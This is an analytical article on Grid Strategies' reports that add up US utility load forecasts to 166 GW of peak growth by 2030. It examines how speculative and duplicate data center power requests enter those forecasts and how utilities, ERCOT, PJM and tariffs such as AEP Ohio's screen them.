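# Grid Strategies' load forecasts and the problem of speculative data center requests

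## Background: electricity demand forecasts and Grid Strategies' reports

A load forecast is a utility's or grid operator's estimate of how much electricity its customers will use in future years. For about two decades these estimates changed little in the United States, because demand hardly grew. Since 2022 they have risen steeply, mainly because developers plan to build so many data centers. Grid Strategies, a consultancy in the Washington, DC area, tracks the national trend by adding up each year the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on Form 714. In the November 2025 edition, *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) put growth in US peak demand through 2030 at 166 gigawatts (GW), a fifth of the present peak, and judged the data center part of that figure too high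 by about 25 GW. One reason for doubt is that a developer can ask a utility for power before it has land, financing or a tenant, and can request power from several utilities at once for a project it will build only once.

### What a load forecast decides

Power plants must produce electricity at the moment it is used, because the grid has historically had very little storage. Plants and lines take years to build, so a utility commits money based on a forecast, long before the demand exists. *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change*, by Tsuchida, Lam and colleagues (2024) at the consultancy The Brattle Group, explains that the forecast informs the integrated resource plan, in which a utility sets out the power plants it expects to build, keep or retire. The forecast also informs the long-term plan for transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power across a region,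 and the programs that pay customers to use less electricity or shift their use to hours of lower demand. These decisions affect rates, because regulators normally let a utility recover the cost of approved plants and lines from its customers over many years.

Forecasters estimate both peak load and energy use. Peak load is the highest rate of use in a season or year, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy use is the total over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). In the filings that Grid Strategies added up, national energy use in 2025 is 4,335 TWh and the summer peak is 829 GW. Average use over the year's 8,760 hours is therefore about 495 GW, or 60% of the peak. This ratio is called the load factor.

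Data centers run day and night, so they have a high load factor, which is average demand as a share of peak demand. Wilson and colleagues cite 82% for the large data centers of Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia. Load factor affects what a utility builds. A battery or a gas turbine that runs for a few hours can cover a short summer peak, while steady demand also calls for plants that produce a lot of energy over the year, such as solar and wind farms or gas plants that run most of the time. Grid Strategies concentrates on the summer peak because it exceeds the winter peak nationally, and because peak load is the measure most closely tied to the need for transmission. This focus can miss problems in places where the grid is under more strain in winter.

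Each forecast covers one planning area, the territory of a utility or a regional grid operator. Georgia Power is a single company with its own forecast. PJM runs the grid across all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, an area with about 50 local utilities. Planners do not forecast households or shops one by one. A large load is a customer big enough to be treated individually, typically above a threshold of somewhere between 20 and 100 MW. Planners usually first learn of such a customer through an interconnection request, an application to the utility for connection and supply at a stated load. The request does not oblige the developer to build.

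### The costs of forecasting too high and too low

If demand falls short of the forecast, a utility can end up with stranded assets, meaning plants or lines that somebody still has to pay for even though the expected customers never came. This happened to American utilities on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s. From 1974 on, each year's ten-year national forecast projected much less growth than the one before. A chart of the successive forecasts became known as the "NERC fan", after the grid body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Utilities had often started construction based on the earlier forecasts. Tsuchida and colleagues count 50 instances, involving 37 new plants, in which regulators refused to let utilities charge customers for some of the cost. The refused costs came to more than $19 billion and helped push two utilities into bankruptcy. Forecasting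 error was one reason for the refusals, but cost overruns at coal and nuclear plants also weighed heavily with regulators.

The episode also made utilities reluctant to build. By 1989 the economist Paul Joskow observed that few seemed willing to build large plants even where an area needed them. Overbuilding returned in the 1990s, this time among independent power producers, and *Strategic Industries Surging* (Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, 2024) lists it among the causes of the later bankruptcies of Calpine and NRG Energy. Investors bear an independent producer's losses and any utility costs that a regulator disallows, while customers of a regulated utility pay for whatever the regulator has approved. According to Wilson and colleagues, Georgia Power designed its forecast to have a 95% probability of being too high. That is a cautious way to avoid a shortage, but it exposes customers to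 the cost of plants and lines they may not need.

If a forecast is too low, spare capacity shrinks and outages become more likely. Old, expensive plants stay in service longer, and the utility may have to ration new connections, in which case factories or data centers go elsewhere and the area loses the jobs and tax revenue. Planners cannot correct the mistake quickly. Wilson and colleagues put the time to construct a new large load at one to two years, compared with an average of five years to connect a new power plant and six to ten to construct a major transmission line.

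Scarcity also raises prices before it causes outages. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, and the auction for 2025/26 cost consumers $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Wilson and colleagues attribute the increase to a supply shortage, and estimate that connecting waiting plants faster could have saved as much as $7 billion. Grid operators were also worried about outages again this winter. Skinner, in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*, reported in November 2026 that NERC expected demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed. As a last resort, grid operators can seek federal emergency authority to make large customers switch to their own backup generators.

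Whether it is worse to forecast too low or too high is disputed. Tsuchida and colleagues argued in 2024 that forecasting too low might now do much more harm, because if a country plans to cut emissions by switching cars, heating and industry to electricity, a grid that is too small will delay the switch. But they used an estimate of 16 GW of data center growth by 2030. Utility forecasts from 2025 include about 90 GW, and building that much capacity is a much larger risk because it depends on demand from a single industry. The case for forecasting high is therefore weaker for data centers than for the broad electrification they had in mind.

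### Why a few large customers break the old methods

US electricity use grew by 8.5% a year in the 1950s and more slowly in every decade after that, down to 0.8% in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s. Efficient lighting was one reason for the slowdown. *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over* (Wilson and Zimmerman, 2023) noted that grid planners forecast growth of only about 0.5% a year over roughly the decade to 2022. At that pace, a forecast that missed by half would be off by only about 2 GW a year nationwide.

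The forecasting method suited the conditions. John D. Wilson, the lead author of the Grid Strategies reports, described it to Latitude Media as an econometric projection driven mainly by the number of new customers and an indicator of economic growth. The forecaster fits a statistical relationship between past demand and such variables, then uses it to project future demand. This works well for homes and small businesses because there are so many of them that unexpected changes, such as one household buying an electric car and another moving away, largely cancel out. Wilson and his co-authors still regard forecasts for these customers as generally reasonable.

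Forecasters can't average over data centers of several hundred megawatts as they can over many small customers. In 2023 Georgia Power expected a summer peak of 17.2 GW in 2028, and some of the individual projects seeking power in its territory exceeded 1,000 MW. A decision about whether to build one of them could therefore change the company's peak by nearly 6%, and forecasters could not predict that decision from the past relationship between demand and the state's economy. If a forecaster gives an all-or-nothing 1,000 MW project an even chance of being built, the sensible entry in the forecast is 500 MW, even though the actual load will be either zero or 1,000 MW. Adding up many projects makes the total more predictable only if their outcomes are independent. Data centers depend on the same few technology companies and the same chip supply, and they share the same uncertainty about whether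 artificial intelligence will earn back what firms are spending on it, so they may well all succeed or all disappoint together.

Tsuchida and colleagues call such loads "lumpy" and contrast them with electric cars and heat pumps, whose growth is uncertain but smooth. They also note that a data center's development can be much quicker than a utility's planning cycle. In a sample of published forecasts they reviewed in 2024, many forecasters included a large load only once they knew of it, for instance because construction had begun, and only a few tried to predict loads they did not yet know of. In *Forecasting for Large Loads*, a study for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a technical association, Wilson and Meyer (2025) list the lack of past data on these facilities and the speed at which the technology changes among the central difficulties. The average operating US data center draws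 roughly 30 to 60 MW, while the average proposed one doubled from 150 to 300 MW between 2023 and 2024, so the past performance of small facilities may be a poor guide to that of large ones.

Utilities have been writing new forecasting methods while data center requests come in. In *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts*, Wilson (2026) told state energy officials that most of the practices now in use are only a few years old and nearly all are still under revision. A few months earlier, he had told Latitude Media that it would probably take a couple of years "before load forecasting becomes boring again."

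Actual consumption is also growing faster. Walton (2026) reported in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* that in September 2026 the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expected electricity use to rise by 2% in 2026 and again in 2027. That is about twice the average pace of 2021 to 2024, but well below the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s.

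### Grid Strategies, its sponsor and its reports

Rob Gramlich founded Grid Strategies in 2017 and is its president. The firm says it works on policy "to enable decarbonization and an affordable, reliable electricity system." Gramlich was an economist at PJM and an adviser to a FERC chairman before he led transmission policy at the American Wind Energy Association, a trade group. Wilson, a vice president, has testified on utility regulation in more than 50 proceedings. His clients include consumer advocates, regulators' staff and clean energy associations. The 2025 report's other two authors are Sophie Meyer, who previously worked for a battery company and for California's utility regulator, and Zach Zimmerman, the firm's director of research and policy.

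Grid Strategies and the sponsor of its load growth reports both want the country to build more transmission. Grid Strategies' *The Team* page lists several pro-transmission groups that Gramlich co-founded, including Americans for a Clean Energy Grid. The sponsor, the Connected Grid Initiative, has paid for the reports since 2023. It is a philanthropic program within the nonprofit Multiplier and aims to at least double US grid capacity by 2050, according to Multiplier's *Connected Grid Initiative* page. Under its earlier name, the Clean Grid Initiative, it also commissioned the Brattle study by Tsuchida and colleagues.

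Each annual report uses load growth to argue for new transmission lines. In the first, Wilson and Zimmerman write that serving new load through transmission between regions costs under $300 million per GW, while building new power plants nearby costs billions of dollars per GW. The 2025 report compares the 888 miles of high-capacity line the country added in 2024 with the roughly 5,000 miles a year that a Department of Energy study had found necessary.

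A large growth figure helps the firm's case for new transmission lines, but the firm has limited room to inflate the total because the underlying filings are public and anyone can add them up again. It also published the doubts about its own headline number, including a page in the 2024 report on whether load growth was a bubble. Its argument for transmission doesn't depend entirely on high growth, either. Wilson and colleagues reason that if one region forecasts 1 GW too much demand and its neighbor 1 GW too little, a line between them lets the neighbor use the surplus. By that reasoning, uncertain forecasts are themselves a reason to build lines, which helps the firm's case whether or not the data centers are built.

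The series so far is short:

- **December 2023:** *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*, by Wilson and Zimmerman, with an addendum six days later. It drew press attention as the first study to show clearly that utility forecasts were rising sharply, with five-year growth of 38 GW.
- **December 2024:** *Strategic Industries Surging*, by Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, which put the figure at 128 GW after recent updates from utilities.
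- **April 2025:** an update in which Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich (2025), in *Strategic Industries Surging*, lowered that total to 120 GW.
- **November 2025:** *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, by all four authors, with the total of 166 GW. It is the latest annual report on the firm's own list, Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*.

Journalists often describe these totals as Grid Strategies' forecasts or estimates, which is misleading. The firm adds up numbers that utilities and grid operators produced by their own differing methods, after removing overlaps and including some newer figures that those bodies have published since filing. It does not have its own model of the American economy or the data center industry. Its staff use judgment in compiling the totals, and more in dividing the growth between data centers and other causes. But if a large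 utility's forecast is too high because it relied too heavily on developers' requests, the national total includes the excess.

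## How the national total is compiled from utility filings

FERC publishes no national total that adjusts for overlaps between planning areas, so Grid Strategies builds one from the individual Form 714 filings. The form doesn't break down demand by type of customer, so the firm uses other documents to estimate how much of the growth comes from data centers.

### What utilities file

A federal regulation, reposted in CustomsMobile's *FERC Form No. 714*, requires a filing from every utility or group of utilities that makes up a planning area with a peak load above 200 MW. The filing is due by June 1 and covers the previous calendar year. According to FERC's *Form 714 Overview*, the utility in charge of resource planning and demand forecasting for the area should file it. In Part III of FERC's *Form 714* (2020), that utility reports the area's hourly demand and its forecasts of summer peak,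 winter peak and annual energy use. For the November 2025 report, Wilson and colleagues counted 66 entities that file these forecasts.

These forecasts can be old by the time anyone adds them up. Wilson and Zimmerman found that planners had generally produced the forecasts filed in 2023 in early 2023 or late 2022. Two large grid operators, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and MISO, rely mainly on their member utilities' forecasts, some of which may have dated from mid-2022. SPP covers central states from North Dakota to New Mexico, and MISO covers 15 states from Minnesota to Louisiana. MISO's forecast at the time was an update of one from 2019 that allowed for electrification but not for new large loads.

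The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Wilson and colleagues explained in the 2024 edition that a region can have more than one reasonable forecast for the same year. MISO's reliability forecast assumes an average year and includes only customers who have committed, while its long-term planning forecast includes further projections and trends. In the Pacific Northwest, utilities forecast a total of 3.1 GW of growth through 2029 in their 2024 filings, while a regional utility association forecast 5.5 GW.

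Some filings contain mistakes, such as figures in the wrong units, and FERC does not appear to check the forecasts for accuracy. A utility that entered kilowatts instead of megawatts would seem to have a thousand times its real load, which is easy to catch, but a typing error that made a forecast 20% too high would be much harder to notice. For its first two editions, Grid Strategies used data from Catalyst Cooperative's *FERC Form 714*, a processed version of the filings that now covers 2006 to 2024.

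Overlaps are harder to deal with than wrong units. Some planning areas lie within others, so adding up every filing would count some customers twice. Grid Strategies' staff use what they call professional judgment to decide which filings to leave out. The tables in the 2025 report list ten planning areas by name and combine the rest, which account for 273 GW of the 2030 peak, in a single row. Anyone trying to reproduce the exact total from the public filings therefore has to make the same choices without a list.

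### From the filings to 166 GW

After these corrections, the 2025 filings add up to a summer peak of 979.5 GW in 2030. Grid Strategies then makes one change, replacing the 2030 peak of 66.3 GW that SPP filed with the 82.0 GW forecast in the draft transmission plan SPP published in October 2025. This adds nearly 16 GW and brings the national total to 995 GW. The 2025 peak in the filings is 829 GW, so five-year growth is 166 GW, or 20%, which is 3.7% a year compounded.

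Without the SPP update, growth would be about 150 GW, or 3.4% a year. One of the report's tables gives the 2030 total as 979.5 GW, but its rows, with SPP at 82.0 GW, add up to 995 GW. Subtracting the 2025 peak from the printed total therefore gives growth of 150 GW, which leaves out the other 16 GW.

Updating SPP's figure is defensible because its filing was out of date, but the update may mix two kinds of forecast. Grid Strategies generally uses forecasts for an average year. It cautioned in its 2024 edition that planners often design transmission for more extreme conditions, such as a peak expected once in ten years. If SPP's draft plan allowed for such conditions, part of the extra 16 GW would reflect a stricter planning standard instead of new customers.

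The starting and ending totals are both forecasts, including the 829 GW for 2025. Each total is a sum of regional peaks, which do not all occur in the same hour, so the country never draws quite that much at once. This has little effect on the growth figure as long as the timing of the regional peaks stays roughly the same.

The filings add up to a winter peak of 720 GW in 2025 and 879 GW in 2030, an increase of 159 GW. Grid Strategies does not update this figure because utilities' announcements about large loads rarely distinguish between seasons. In the filings alone, the winter peak grows by more than the summer peak, although the summer peak remains higher.

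Utilities have also left some expected demand out of their forecasts. PacifiCorp, a western utility, no longer includes new data center customers because it expects them to provide their own power supply. That makes sense for a company deciding which plants to build, but the national total therefore understates how much electricity data centers may use. The total also excludes load adjustments that PJM was considering in September 2025, which could have added as much as 27 GW to its 2030 forecast.

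### Where the growth is

Forecast growth is concentrated in a few planning areas. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, accounts for about a tenth of the national peak today and almost a third of the forecast growth. CAISO, in the table below, is California's main grid operator.

| Planning area | Summer peak in 2030 (GW) | Growth from 2025 (GW) | Growth (%) | Share of national growth (%) |
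|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 138.9 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 32 |
| PJM | 183.9 | 29.7 | 19.3 | 18 |
| SPP | 82.0 | 24.2 | 41.8 | 15 |
| MISO | 145.5 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 9 |
| Georgia Power | 25.8 | 8.0 | 45.2 | 5 |
| CAISO | 52.9 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 4 |
| All others | 366.3 | 28.5 | 8.4 | 17 |
| **Total** | **995.3** | **166.0** | **20.0** | **100** |

Forecast growth is much slower in some regions. New England's grid operator, which has seen little data center activity, forecasts growth of 0.6% a year, compared with 10.1% in ERCOT. Florida Power & Light's 2025 forecast for 2030 was 2.5 GW lower than its 2022 forecast for the same year.

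Because so much of the growth is in three areas, the national figure depends heavily on how a few organizations treat requests from large customers. ERCOT raised its forecast for 2030 from 90.3 GW in the 2024 filing to 138.9 GW in the 2025 filing, which accounts for more than half of the increase in the national total as filed. ERCOT had already cut 62 GW from its member utilities' figures. Without that cut, forecast national growth would have been about 228 GW.

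### Dividing the growth by cause

To estimate what is behind the growth, Wilson and colleagues read the planning documents that utilities and grid operators publish alongside their forecasts. They found or inferred a useful breakdown for forecasts covering about 90% of national load, and arrived at these rounded figures:

- **Data centers:** 90 GW, about 55% of the growth
- **Industry and manufacturing:** 30 GW
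- **Oil, gas and mining:** 10 GW
- **Everything else:** 30 GW, including electric vehicles, electric heating and ordinary growth in homes and businesses

The figures add up to 160 GW because of rounding. The documents behind them vary widely in quality. California's detailed forecast attributes 2.4 GW of growth through 2030 to electric transportation, 2.0 GW to electric heating and other building uses, and 2.0 GW to data centers. At the other extreme, SPP knew in 2024 the size and location of the large loads its members expected, but did not ask whether each one was a data center. Utilities don't separate artificial intelligence from other computing in any public forecast, so the 90 GW includes cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud services.

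Earlier estimates also show how rough the split is. In December 2024 Grid Strategies attributed 90 GW or more of the 128 GW of forecast growth to data centers. In the April 2025 update, Wilson and colleagues lowered this to about 80 GW out of 120 GW, and said the estimate relied on "informed speculation" for regions without a usable breakdown. By November it was 90 GW out of 166 GW. Total forecast growth had risen by 46 GW since April, but the data center part by only about 10 GW. Some of the difference may be real growth in other sectors, and some probably arises because utilities had begun to publish more about industrial customers. The data center figure could easily be off by 10 GW.

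Data centers get most of the attention because they are the largest part of the forecast, but the industrial part could also turn out too high. About half of the industrial part is in Texas, where ERCOT's forecast includes some 8 GW for hydrogen production by 2030. According to the 2024 edition, the Department of Energy had counted 3.8 GW of announced or planned hydrogen projects nationwide that May, with only 0.1 GW in operation. ERCOT was forecasting more than twice that national total at a time when federal support for hydrogen was uncertain.

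### Why a load factor of 96% looks wrong

The filings imply that energy use will grow faster than peak load. With the SPP update, annual use rises by 1,394 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or an average of 159 GW over the 8,760 hours in a year. Dividing that average by the 166 GW of added peak gives a load factor of 96% for the new demand, compared with about 60% for the system today.

Wilson told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that he first thought the 96% was a mistake. He said a few facilities may run at 95% to 100% of their peak load all year, but most have to shut down for maintenance at some point, perhaps for a week. Dominion reported a lower measured value of 82% for its large data centers, and Duke Energy, the main utility in the Carolinas, plans for 80% from new large loads.

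The gap is too wide for data centers alone to explain. If the 90 GW of data centers ran at an 82% load factor, they would use 74 GW on average, and the remaining 76 GW of peak growth would have to account for 85 GW of average use, a load factor of 112%. No single facility can exceed 100%, but a region's growth can if customers mainly increase their use outside summer peak hours. In New York, for example, electric heating raises winter energy use without adding to the summer peak, and the load factor for new demand is 150%.

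ERCOT and PJM, which together account for over half of the new energy, are also above 100%. ERCOT forecasts an extra 498 TWh a year, or 57 GW on average, but only 53 GW of extra summer peak, which makes the ratio 107%. The same calculation for PJM gives 103%. Part of the reason may be that both forecast more growth in winter than in summer. In ERCOT, some customers also cut their use when the grid is under strain. Wilson and Zimmerman noted in 2023 that ERCOT's peak forecast therefore left out part of the load of large flexible customers, mostly cryptocurrency miners. But Wilson and colleagues suspect that some forecasters assume data centers will run at or near full load all year.

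If all the new load ran at 82%, it would use about 1,190 TWh a year, roughly 200 TWh less than the forecast. That difference is nearly 5% of the country's current electricity use. A utility that plans for the higher figure may build more power plants than it needs, even if its peak forecast is right.

Grid Strategies' report also has two figures for growth in energy use because of how it treated SPP. In the filings alone, energy use rises from 4,335 to 5,591 TWh, or 29%. The draft transmission plan gave a new peak for SPP, so Grid Strategies estimated the matching energy use and added 138 TWh, which brings the increase to 32%. Grid Strategies says it based the estimate on a load factor from SPP's own filing. That filing implies a load factor of about 65% for SPP's whole system, but 138 TWh is what nearly 16 GW would use running at full power every hour of the year. The adjustment looks too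 high, but it has little effect on the national load factor, which is still about 95% without it because the utilities' filings already contained unrealistic values.

### Comparing one edition with another

A chart near the start of the 2025 report shows forecast five-year growth rising from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 38 GW, 64 GW and then 166 GW. All four numbers are utilities' forecasts for 2025 to 2030, made in successive years. The first three come from Form 714 alone, but the last includes the SPP update. Without that update, the 2025 figure is 150 GW, which is about six times the 2022 figure and still supports the main finding.

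The jump in the final year is more misleading. By the end of 2024 Grid Strategies had already gone beyond the filings, and the press had reported the result: Utility Dive led its story that December with 128 GW. The 2025 report mentions this adjusted total in its text but leaves it off the chart. Each edition's own figures show a steadier rise:

| Edition | Period | Growth from filings alone (GW) | Growth with updates (GW) |
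|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2023–2028 | 38 | none added |
| December 2024 | 2024–2029 | 67 | 128 |
| April 2025 update | 2024–2029 | 67 | 120 |
| November 2025 | 2025–2030 | 150 | 166 |

According to the chart, forecast growth rose by a factor of 2.6 in a year. With updates included on both sides, it rose 38% from the April total. Much of the difference comes from ERCOT, for which Grid Strategies had already added 41 GW by April 2025, months before a comparable increase appeared in the filings.

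Grid Strategies has also become stricter about which updates it accepts. In December 2024 it added 61 GW for four regions using preliminary information. Georgia Power seemed to include about half of its request pipeline in its forecast, so Wilson and colleagues applied that share to the latest pipeline and added 7.3 GW. When Georgia Power published its new forecast, the increase was 2.2 GW. The estimate for PJM was also too high, at 15.2 GW against an actual 10.4 GW. ERCOT's forecast went up by another 4 GW, which offset part of the error. For the 2025 edition, Grid Strategies accepted only forecasts that a planning area had published as final or was about to approve formally.

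Public statements can be even less reliable than preliminary data. In November 2023 the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, told its board to expect growth of 1 GW a year for at least three years. Wilson and Zimmerman took this as a sign that the next filing would be higher, but the authority forecast lower growth in its 2024 filing.

Grid Strategies had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so 166 GW remains its current figure. Wilson was still using the November 2025 numbers in February 2026, in slides for NASEO, the national association of state energy officials. Individual regions have newer forecasts. According to Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs*, ERCOT's long-term forecast reaches 154 GW by 2035. Ascend, an energy consultancy, has its own forecast of a 120 GW peak in Texas in 2030, about 19 GW below the Texas figure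 in Grid Strategies' total.

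## How speculative and duplicate requests enter forecasts, and how they are screened

Most of the data center growth in the national total began as requests that developers filed with local utilities. Many of those requests will never lead to a building, so utilities rarely put the full amount in a forecast. The accuracy of the 166 GW depends largely on how far they mark the requests down. Wilson and Meyer's study for the Energy Systems Integration Group describes in detail how utilities do this, drawing on presentations by 17 utilities, grid operators and other forecasters, and on a review of more than two dozen forecasts.

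### Why developers file several requests for one project

A data center developer usually wants power as soon as possible but can't tell which utility can supply it first. Where existing lines can't carry the new load, the developer could wait years for new ones, so it applies at several sites and goes ahead where the connection comes soonest or the terms are best. Wilson and Meyer note that some of the largest technology companies plan from the start to cancel the sites they don't need.

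A duplicate request is not necessarily speculative. A company with financing and a firm need for computing power may file three requests and be almost certain to build one data center, while a developer without a tenant may file a single request for a data center that nobody ever builds. Deposits work better against speculative developers than against duplicate requests, because a rich company may be willing to pay three deposits to keep its options open. For this reason, Wilson and Meyer doubt that financial requirements alone will remove the major uncertainties.

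Requests can also be too large for projects that do go ahead. A developer that rents space to several tenants often applies before it knows what equipment they will install, so it asks for the most they could need. Some tenants wait to see the price of power before they sign.

Utilities rarely learn about a developer's alternative sites because developers treat their plans as commercial secrets and utilities don't share customer data with each other. Sometimes a utility doesn't know which company will use the data center. Privacy rules can also limit how much a utility's forecasters see of the applications that other departments receive.

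### From request to forecast

A large-load customer usually contacts the utility informally before filing an interconnection request, and the utility then studies what new equipment the project would need. Next, the customer signs a letter of authorization, which allows design and construction of the connection to begin and almost always requires a financial commitment. The final contract is the electric service agreement, which sets the level of service, the contract length and usually a minimum bill. Some utilities sign it years ahead and others only in the last year before service starts, so a project without a final contract may be further along at one utility than at another.

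All the utilities Wilson and Meyer interviewed include contracted projects, but they differ on which other projects to count. Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM, starts with 20 GW of projects with financial and construction commitments and leaves out another 45 GW of requests. It then assumes that the committed projects will on average reach 70% of their stated load, which leaves 14 GW. Oncor, a large Texas utility, counts a project without a contract if the customer has taken at least two concrete steps, such as proving control of the site, paying study fees, or stating that the request is not a duplicate.

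Wilson and Meyer recommend that every large-load forecast use five metrics and state each one separately:

| Metric | What the forecaster estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project realization | Share of projects that enter service | California's middle case counts 70% of projects with signed agreements and 33% of those with active applications |
| Energization date | When service begins, including delays | Georgia Power applies a range of expected delays |
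| Load realization | Peak load a finished project reaches, as a share of the load requested | California uses 67%, from one utility's past data |
| Load ramping | How quickly a new facility grows to its peak | MISO assumes 20% of the peak per year for data centers |
| Load factor or load shape | Average use as a share of peak, or use hour by hour | MISO has used a load factor of 75% for all large loads |

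The first and third metrics are multiplied together. In California's middle case, a 100 MW data center with a signed agreement adds 47 MW to the forecast once it is fully running, and one with only an active application adds 22 MW. Many utilities combine the two rates into a single discount. If a utility says it expects 500 MW from a pipeline of 1,500 MW, outsiders can't tell whether it expects a third of the projects to open at full size or two thirds to open at half size. The difference affects where the utility needs new lines, and combining the rates makes the forecast harder to check later.

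Wilson and Meyer estimate that the national pipeline holds several hundred gigawatts of requests. After the discounts, these make up only part of the 166 GW. American Electric Power (AEP), a holding company with utilities in 11 states, had 190 GW of requests in 2025, more than the forecast growth for the whole country, and customer commitments for 24 GW. RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, reports in *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* that, as of May 2026, projects in Georgia Power's pipeline could add over 68 GW by 2032, roughly four times the utility's historic peak. More than 60 GW of that was still in early technical review, without binding commitments. In its 2025 filing, Georgia Power had forecast only 8 GW of growth by 2030. So a news story about a huge pipeline of doubtful requests is not in itself evidence that the forecast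 is too high.

### An illustrative example

Suppose that a developer plans one 1,000 MW data center and files a request for it with three utilities. It is certain to build at one of the three sites, and each utility knows only about its own request. The effect on the national total depends on the project realization rate the utilities use:

| Rate each utility applies | Each utility's forecast (MW) | National total (MW) | Error (MW) |
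|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 3,000 | +2,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,500 | +500 |
| One third | 333 | 1,000 | 0 |

The utilities can get the total right without knowing about the duplicates. If developers have usually filed three requests for each project they built, about a third of the past requests in each utility's records will have led to a data center. A utility that uses this rate has already corrected for duplicates, so if it also removed the requests it suspected of being duplicates, it would forecast too little load. The same rate covers speculative requests. If the developer of a 1,000 MW project had only a 60% chance of building it anywhere, past requests for such projects would have a realization rate of 20%, and the three utilities' forecasts would add up to 600 MW.

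Even when the total is right, each utility's forecast for its own territory is wrong. Two of them each plan for 333 MW that never comes, and the third has to serve 1,000 MW. The correction also depends on developers' filing habits staying the same. If power becomes harder to get and developers start filing five requests per project, a rate of one third gives a total of 1,667 MW instead of 1,000 MW. This overestimate would come when the pipeline was growing fastest.

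Most utilities have few past data center projects to go on, so they have to use judgment, and they may all err in the same direction. Suppose 50 utilities each make an error of about 200 MW. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the national total will typically be off by about 1,400 MW (200 times the square root of 50). If all 50 are too high, the total will be off by about 10,000 MW. Wilson and Meyer think the actual errors are probably correlated, partly because utilities receive duplicate requests for the same projects.

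### What happened to past requests in Texas

Wilson and Meyer found no published study that checked a utility's large-load forecasts against results, understandably, since most utilities made no such forecasts until 2023 or 2024. But ERCOT has compared past requests with what customers later did. Of the large-load projects due to be in service in 2024, 55.4% were in service by February 2025. Data centers with start dates from 2022 to 2024 drew 49.8% of the load they had requested, and the average delay was 218 days.

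According to RMI, ERCOT's 2025 forecast assumed that contracted loads would start 180 days late and that only half of the requested load would appear. Wilson and Meyer report that ERCOT's adjustments cut its utilities' forecast of large loads in 2030 from 117 GW to 48 GW, or 41% of the original. RMI puts the share at 37%, perhaps because it counts requested load differently. These adjustments matter more than any others in the country because ERCOT accounts for a large share of national load growth.

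These results may understate how much load will eventually arrive. Projects were delayed by seven months on average, so some of those missing in February 2025 were probably late and may have opened since. New data centers also take years to reach full load. Dominion has found that cloud companies' facilities need three to five years and multi-tenant ones five to seven, so the load of a data center that opened in 2023 may still have been growing when ERCOT measured it.

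The 50% rate may do little to correct for duplicate requests. If ERCOT measured it on data centers that had opened, it reflects how oversized their requests were but excludes projects that went elsewhere. The 55.4% figure includes such cancellations but doesn't separate them from delays.

### Charging developers for a place in the pipeline

When forecasters discount the pipeline, they leave weak requests in it and guess how many there are. Large-load tariffs are meant to make developers withdraw those requests by requiring payments and commitments that only a serious project can justify. Ohio regulators approved one for AEP Ohio in 2025. It requires data center developers to show that they are financially viable, pay nonrefundable study fees, and pay an exit fee if they break the contract.

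The tariff greatly reduced AEP Ohio's pipeline of requests, which had stood at 30 GW, nearly three times the utility's usual peak. The Electric Power Supply Association (EPSA), which represents independent power producers, reports in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026) that about 13 GW went on to engineering studies and customers signed contracts for 5.6 GW. According to RMI, AEP Ohio already had 12.2 GW under contract, so the utility now expects 17.8 GW of contracted data centers to come online through 2035.

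AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third, to 7.6 GW. At Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, the forecast fell by about half, to 3.2 GW, after a tariff settlement. The settlement requires long-term financial commitments and regulators' approval for any cut in contracted capacity. Both forecasts appear to cover only large loads, because they are well below the utilities' historic peaks, although RMI describes them as system-wide.

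Some of the other 24 GW of requests in Ohio may have been for real projects. Some developers may have moved to a state with easier terms, and others may have kept a duplicate request they had already filed elsewhere. The tariff made AEP Ohio's own forecast more credible, but the fall in its pipeline can't show how much data center demand disappeared nationally.

EPSA has an interest in the question because its members compete with power plants that regulated utilities build at their customers' risk. It has argued that all of a developer's inquiries are counted in regional demand assessments, even when there are several. This describes the pipeline of requests well but overstates the effect on forecasts, because many utilities exclude or discount early requests.

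PJM now applies a similar test of commitment when it forecasts load. Local utilities ask PJM to add large loads to its forecast, and since the 2026 edition it has applied stricter rules to these requests. A project due within three years must have a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or a construction commitment. For later projects, developers must show progress, such as control of a site, or PJM discounts the load. A project due in 2030 fell outside the three-year window in the 2026 forecast, so it could still be included on weaker evidence. The PJM figures in Grid Strategies' national total predate these rules.

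Data center companies sometimes object that utilities discount their load requests too much. STACK Infrastructure, a developer, complained that Silicon Valley Power, a California utility, had planned for much less load than STACK requested for a finished building, and said that this kept it from leasing the whole facility. If a utility discounts a request by half and builds only enough equipment to supply that amount, the customer can't use more, so the discount will look accurate even if it was too large. Low load realization in past data may therefore partly reflect a shortage of power rather than exaggerated requests.

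### Rules on disclosure and forecasting

Because utilities can't see each other's applications, several states and grid operators have started asking developers about their other sites. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to disclose alternative sites in the state. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, asks customers about alternative sites and lowers a project's score accordingly. MISO looks for identical building plans filed in different places and treats each matching project as less likely to be built.

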